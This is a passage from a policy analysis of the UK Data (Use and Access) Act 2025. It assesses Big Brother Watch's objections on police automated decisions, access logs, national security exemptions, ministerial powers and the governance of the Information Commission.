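The group's claim that there would be no route to redress is slightly overstated. The government's *Factsheet 4 intelligence services processing* (2018) lists rights to see data, correct it and object to its use. These rights may help little in practice, because the services have a national security exemption and a person who does not know about the flag has no reason to exercise them.

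Big Brother Watch also wrongly said that, under this part of the Bill, decisions with legal effects would no longer automatically count as significant. It based this on a line the Bill deleted from section 97, but the Bill also extended the equivalent rule in section 96 to cover both sections, so the protection remains.

The 2025 briefing leaves out a better objection, which concerns joint operations. Sections 89 and 90 of the DUA Act let police forces specified by ministers in regulations work with the intelligence services under Part 4. Before approving an arrangement, the Home Secretary must consult the regulator and decide that national security requires it. The Home Secretary must then review it at least once a year. Each approval lasts up to five years, and people directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. While an approval is in force, the looser test for automated decisions also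 applies to the police.

### Police logs

The 2018 Act requires the police to log each time someone consults or discloses personal data on their automated systems. The log originally had to include a justification. Section 82 of the DUA Act removes that requirement, but the log must still record the date and time and, as far as possible, identify the user.

Ministers reasoned that an officer misusing a database was unlikely to record an honest reason, and that building the recording function into police systems was technically difficult. Big Brother Watch accepted that requiring a justification would not stop every abuse, but argued that it discourages casual searches. It cited a BBC report about a Derbyshire officer who allegedly used a police database to find a woman on Instagram.

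A false justification can itself be evidence, which weakens the government's first reason. An investigator could compare it with the officer's cases and ask about any mismatch. The remaining log still shows who looked at the data and when, and the ICO's *Who must keep logs?* suggests that telling staff about logging may deter misuse. Parliament made the change anyway, and it took effect in August 2025.

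### National security certificates

In 2023 Big Brother Watch also proposed deleting clause 24(7) of the DPDI Bill, which would have widened the national security certificates that ministers can sign for the police. The DUA Bill brought the change back, but the group's 2025 briefing did not repeat the objection. The change became section 88 of the Act.

Previously, the police could restrict certain rights, such as a person's right to see their data, on national security grounds. A minister could certify under section 79 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* that a restriction was "a necessary and proportionate measure". The new section 78A, *National security exemption* (2018), goes much further and can exempt the police from most data protection principles, people's rights over their data, and some enforcement powers, where national security requires it. Ministers said this gave the police the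 same exemptions businesses and the intelligence services already had.

Big Brother Watch was right about the scale of the change but wrong about some details. It said certificates would become "solely general", but the amended section 79, *National security* (2018), says only that they "may" describe the data in general terms. Certificates were already conclusive evidence, and people directly affected can still challenge them. The group also said the old certificates lacked any test of necessity and proportionality, but the old section included those words. The amendment removed them, so the exemption now need only be "required", and the group missed the chance to object to this.

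The exemption can also set aside the rights in sections 50A to 50C, which cover automated decisions. In a national security case, the police might therefore avoid even the human review that section 50C requires as a condition of secrecy.

### Whether the police are using the new rules

All these changes are now law. The national security exemption took effect on 5 September 2025 and the joint processing rules on 17 November. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the new rules on automated decisions into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone who was entitled to written notice of an earlier police decision keeps the old safeguards.

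There is little public evidence of how much the police use solely automated decisions. The ICO's guidance *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, written under the old law, described those with adverse outcomes as "rarely used" in law enforcement. The ICO's June 2026 update to its police guidance gives no example of a force using the new freedom. Sections 50A to 50C do not require forces to publish how many decisions they automate, and section 50C lets forces withhold some of these decisions from the people affected, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

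## Ministers' powers and the independence of the data protection regulator

The DUA Act lets ministers decide by regulations which automated decisions the new safeguards cover. It also lets them add to the purposes for which organisations may use personal data without weighing the effect on people. Big Brother Watch opposed these powers in both Bills, along with changes to the ICO that it said would politicise the regulator.

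### The balancing test and the list that bypasses it

Any organisation that uses personal data needs a lawful basis. One flexible basis is "legitimate interests", which covers an organisation's own aims or someone else's, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. A shop that wants to film customers to deter theft must therefore weigh the benefit against their privacy, and cannot rely on this basis if their privacy matters more. A customer who thinks the shop judged this wrongly can complain to the regulator.

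The DUA Act removes this test for recognised legitimate interests, listed in a new annex to the UK GDPR, which include national security, public security, defence, emergencies and crime. An organisation must still need the data for the listed purpose, but it no longer has to consider whether that purpose justifies the effect on people. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill for Committee Stage* (2025) repeats a warning from the data protection lawyer Alex Lawrence-Archer that someone could cite crime to film their neighbours' homes. The necessity test should rule out a camera pointed at a bedroom window, but perhaps not one that covers a shared path all day.

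Viscount Camrose told peers in March 2024 that some organisations feared the legal consequences of getting the balancing test wrong. Big Brother Watch replied that the test is meant to cause that fear. This is a good answer for a shop planning its cameras, which has time to think, but a weaker one in an emergency, when hesitating to share someone's data could do more harm than sharing it.

The group also argued that organisations could very likely already use data for the listed purposes, either as a task in the public interest or after applying the balancing test. If so, the original list changes fairly little, and the power to extend it matters more.

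### "Workplace productivity" as a future addition

Ministers can add a purpose if it serves one of the public objectives in Article 23 of the UK GDPR, such as public health, taxation or the UK's economic interests. They must also "have regard to" people's interests and rights. This protects people less than the balancing test does, because a minister can consider those rights and still add the purpose.

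Big Brother Watch imagined a future minister adding "workplace productivity" on economic grounds, which it said would "open the floodgates" to intrusive surveillance of staff. This could happen, but not as easily as the group implied. The minister would need a defensible case that the change served the country's economic interests, or a court could quash the regulations. Employers would then have to show that they needed each kind of monitoring. Article 22B would also stop them from letting software alone dismiss people on this basis. But an employer that met these conditions could still record every keystroke without weighing the effect on its staff, and the group was right to object to that.

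Regulations extending the list need the approval of both Houses under the affirmative procedure. Big Brother Watch considered this a weak check because MPs had last refused to approve such regulations in 1978. It added that the procedure does not entail a Commons debate, which is true of the main chamber but misleading, because MPs usually debate these regulations in a small committee. The bigger weakness is that neither House can amend the regulations, so a member who likes most of a proposal has to accept all of it or vote against it.

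The group also warned that people who objected to a purpose being on the list might have to take legal action against the regulations to contest the use of their data for it. Someone who thought a company did not need their data for a listed purpose could still complain to the regulator.

Big Brother Watch's objection to the provision on direct marketing, which it called a significant watering down of standards, was weaker. Both Bills named direct marketing as something that "may be" a legitimate interest, but recital 47 of the GDPR already described it in much the same way. Direct marketing is also not on the list of recognised interests, so firms must still apply the balancing test.

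### Reusing data for a new purpose

Ministers have a similar power over purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation which collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The DUA Act lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including crime, public security, taxation and safeguarding vulnerable people, and ministers can add to the list. Big Brother Watch suggested that if they added workplace productivity, a shop could use its anti-theft cameras to assess how hard its staff were working.

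In 2023 Big Brother Watch complained that this power left out the existing requirement for exemptions to be proportionate and respect the essence of people's rights. In 2025 it said only that the drafting was unclear about this. The later criticism is fairer, because ministers must already comply with the Human Rights Act, which requires regulations that interfere with privacy to be proportionate.

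Big Brother Watch drafted amendments to the DPDI Bill that would have deleted both powers. On the DUA Bill it asked MPs to reject the whole clause on recognised legitimate interests but proposed nothing specific on reuse. A briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, published by UK Parliament, made a narrower proposal to restrict ministers' power to add new interests.

The group's objection had strong support from the Lords committee that checks whether Bills give ministers too much power to make law. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) called both powers "inappropriate" and recommended removing them from the DPDI Bill. The government had argued that it might need to act quickly if organisations ran into new difficulties with the balancing test, or if the new rules on reuse had unintended effects. The committee was unconvinced. It replied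 that the balancing test had been in the UK GDPR from the start and that almost any new law can have unforeseen consequences. Ministers could also use the powers to change policy, not just to correct mistakes.

### Deciding what counts as a human decision

Article 22D lets ministers declare by regulation that there "is, or is not" meaningful human involvement in a type of decision, and whether that type of decision has a "similarly significant" effect. These two criteria determine whether someone gets the Article 22C safeguards.

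If a minister declared that rejection at the first stage of recruitment is not similarly significant, the job applicant in the earlier example would lose all four safeguards. The minister could get the same result by declaring that a manager's quick look at a ranked list counts as meaningful involvement. Regulations could also settle both questions in the applicant's favour.

Big Brother Watch did not mention that ministers' power to declare which decisions are significant does not extend to decisions with a legal effect. A minister therefore could not declare that refusing someone a statutory benefit is insignificant, but could still take such refusals outside the safeguards by declaring that some minor human step in them was meaningful.

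Section 50D of the 2018 Act gives ministers the same powers over police decisions. It also lets them specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement when a force has withheld the safeguards and must reconsider a decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, regulations on the meaning of human involvement or significance may also amend section 50A, which makes section 50D a Henry VIII power in the usual sense. Article 22D does not let ministers amend Article 22A, although a declaration under Article 22D could have much the same effect.

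In 2023 Big Brother Watch called these "some of the most extraordinary Henry VIII powers" it had ever seen. It argued that Parliament makes the law and independent courts interpret it, so a minister who declares what a law's words mean is doing the courts' job. The government said in its explanatory notes to the DUA Bill that the powers would provide "legal clarity" about when safeguards apply, as technology and public expectations changed. The group replied that governments provide clarity by making laws, not by interpreting them.

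This goes too far as a constitutional claim. Regulations often define terms in Acts, and these would set general rules for types of decision rather than decide individual cases. Courts could also strike them down if a minister exceeded the power. The practical worry is stronger, because government departments use automated systems themselves. A minister could loosen the rules for a colleague's department while a claimant was arguing in court that its officials had merely clicked "confirm".

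### The dispute over the word "vary"

The DPDI Bill would also have let ministers amend Article 22C to add or "vary" safeguards. The government told the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee that this power could not weaken anyone's protection because it did not allow ministers to remove safeguards. The committee disagreed, because a minister could, for example, "vary" the right to human intervention so that it applied only to a limited range of decisions, and many people would then lose it. The committee recommended an explicit ban on using the power to reduce protection, covering decisions made by the police as well as by everyone else.

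Baroness Jones tabled two amendments to put this recommendation into the Bill, and Lord Clement-Jones signed both. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* also includes his own amendments, which went further. They would have let ministers declare that human involvement was not meaningful or that a decision was significant, but never the reverse. Every use of these powers would therefore have brought more decisions under the safeguards.

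The DUA Act adopted the substance of the committee's recommendation. Ministers may use regulations about safeguards to require extra measures, add detail such as deadlines, or declare a particular measure inadequate, but not to amend Article 22C. They could therefore set a deadline for the job applicant's human review, but could not use this power to remove the review.

Parliament did not adopt Lord Clement-Jones's one-way version of the other powers, and the words "is, or is not" remain in Article 22D and section 50D. Ministers cannot weaken the safeguards, but they can still decide that a group of people is not entitled to them. The committee had not objected to this in its 2024 report, so Big Brother Watch had less support on this point than in its campaign against the powers over lawful use and reuse.

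### Baroness Jones in opposition and in government

On 25 March 2024 Baroness Jones, then in opposition, supported an amendment to delete the power to extend the list of recognised legitimate interests. She quoted the committee's view that the grounds for using personal data "go to the heart" of data protection law. She told Viscount Camrose there was "no strong reason for needing that extra power", since existing law covered his examples.

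Eight months later she moved the second reading of the DUA Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records. The Bill included the power she had tried to delete. Big Brother Watch reprinted her earlier speech as an annex to its 2025 briefing and complained that Labour had offered no new reason for wanting the power.

The complaint is fair for recognised legitimate interests. Her record is more consistent on automated decisions, because the Act bars ministers from weakening the Article 22C safeguards, much as her own amendment would have done. She had also signed an amendment to stop ministers using their powers to reduce protection for children's data, but Article 22D as enacted does not include that restriction.

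Criticism from Parliament continued under Labour. Four days before the second reading, Krupa (2024) reported in *UK data reform's ministerial discretionary powers questioned by lawmakers* that a parliamentary committee was "not satisfied" with the case for leaving some of the changes to regulations. Open Rights Group called the powers "arbitrary and unaccountable" in its *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025).

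### The regulator's new duties

The DPDI Bill would have let the Secretary of State set strategic priorities that the ICO would have had to consider in its work. The statement of priorities would have gone through the negative procedure, so it would have stood unless Parliament objected. A separate clause would have required the ICO to have regard to promoting innovation and competition, fighting crime, and public and national security.

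Big Brother Watch asked MPs to delete both clauses. It argued that the ICO also polices the government's own use of data and should not take its priorities from ministers. A minister whose department was under investigation for a data breach could have set priorities that steered the ICO toward other work. The group was right to see a conflict of interest, but wrong to say that the minister could issue "directions". The ICO would have had to consider the minister's priorities but would not have been bound to follow them.

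Labour dropped the strategic priorities and kept the duties on innovation, competition, crime and security. Big Brother Watch repeated its complaint that the innovation and competition duty treats the public's data as "a resource ripe for exploitation". The duty is milder than this suggests, because the Act makes protecting personal data part of the regulator's principal objective and requires the regulator to consider innovation and competition only where they are relevant.

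The group was also inconsistent about the phrase "have regard to". It dismissed the words as weak when they required ministers to consider people's rights, but treated them as a serious threat when they required the regulator to consider business. Both readings could be right if ministers and the regulator respond to different pressures, but Big Brother Watch did not make that argument. Companies, unlike most individuals, can afford to sue a regulator that ignores their interests.

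Big Brother Watch's 2025 recommendations did not include an amendment on the regulator. Open Rights Group backed an amendment in the Lords that would remove the extra objectives and state clearly that the ICO must investigate infringements. Delli Santi argued that a regulator works better with a clear role.

Paul Arnold, the regulator's chief executive, rejected the idea of a conflict in July 2026. He wrote that protecting people, enabling innovation and having regard for economic growth "should be inseparable", LaCasse reported in *UK Information Commission takes shape with non-executive board appointments*. These aims will sometimes conflict. If a company has built a profitable product on data it should not have used, the regulator may have to choose between ordering it to stop and letting it carry on.

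### Who chooses the regulator

Both Bills replaced the single Information Commissioner with a board. Big Brother Watch objected that the Secretary of State would appoint its members and contrasted this with the ICO's "more independent governance structure".

Under the old system, ministers in effect chose the one person who held all the regulator's legal powers. The ICO describes John Edwards, the last Commissioner, as a Crown appointee accountable to Parliament, but the Crown appointed him on the government's recommendation. Under the new system, a minister who wanted a compliant regulator would need several sympathetic board members.

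The objection is stronger when applied to terms of office. A Commissioner could serve for up to seven years and could not be reappointed, so had no reason to please ministers in the hope of another term. The first members of the new board have three-year terms, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning*. Ministers will therefore be able to reshape the board more often.

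The government defended the board as normal practice. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026) said that shared decisions would make the leadership more diverse and resilient, and compared the model to that of Ofcom, the media regulator. Nicola Wood, the ICO's senior independent director, also supported the change, writing in the *Senior Independent Director's report* that board members had "long wanted" it and that most other UK regulators worked in a similar way.

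Edwards broadly supported both Bills. Big Brother Watch cited his wish for the ICO to remain "trusted, fair and impartial" as if it counted against the DPDI Bill, but he had welcomed the Bill's return in the same March 2023 statement. He still wanted changes, and the law firm Wiggin notes that he asked for the ICO to keep a power to designate further uses of data as high risk. He later said the DUA Bill's reforms would "significantly improve the ICO's ability to function effectively", in a passage that a minister read out, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. His support is good evidence that the board would work in practice, but weaker evidence about independence, because the risk lies in whom future ministers appoint.

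### The Information Commission in 2026

Edwards stepped back in February 2026 during an independent workplace investigation into his conduct, and resigned on 19 June. The government announced seven non-executive members on 15 July and began recruiting a chair, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). When the Information Commission took over on 30 September, it still had no permanent chair, and Arnold was leading it as interim chief executive.

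The members LaCasse lists include a former deputy chair of Ofcom, a former IBM executive, an investor and the chair of the British Science Association. Markson (2026), in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, reported that another member, Scott McPherson, was a director general in four government departments. Privacy Laws & Business observed that the members' experience did not include data protection law. None of this shows political bias, and a former official may know how departments conceal mistakes. But a board without expertise in data protection law will depend heavily on its staff when it challenges a government lawyer's reading of the Act.

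The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which now sponsors the regulator, launched a review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance on 26 November. Karon Monaghan KC is leading the review and expects to report in early 2027. According to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), it will also examine the regulator's relationship with the department. It could therefore provide the first detailed evidence on Big Brother Watch's fear of government influence, though DCMS commissioned it to learn lessons after Edwards's departure.

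Ministers have made regulations to prepare for the new body, but these do not show how ministers will use the powers Big Brother Watch opposed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) rely on section 139 of the Act, a general power to make consequential changes, rather than Article 22D or section 50D. In July the government asked for evidence on how data protection law affects AI, which could lead it to consider using Article 22D.

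### The EU's verdict

Open Rights Group's *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill Henry VIII Powers* (2025) argued that ministers would either never use their new powers or use them in ways that would cause the UK to lose its adequacy status. The briefing overlooks the possibility that ministers might use Article 22D to extend the safeguards to more people, which would give the EU little reason to object.

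The European Commission renewed the UK's adequacy status for six years in December 2025. EU law required it to consider whether the UK had an effective and independent regulator, so the renewal implies that it found the new board and duties acceptable as set out in law. It made the decision seven months before ministers named the first board members. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, had been more cautious that October, drawing attention to ministers' new powers to change the rules by regulations and asking the Commission to monitor them. The Commission can suspend or withdraw adequacy if UK data protection later weakens too much.
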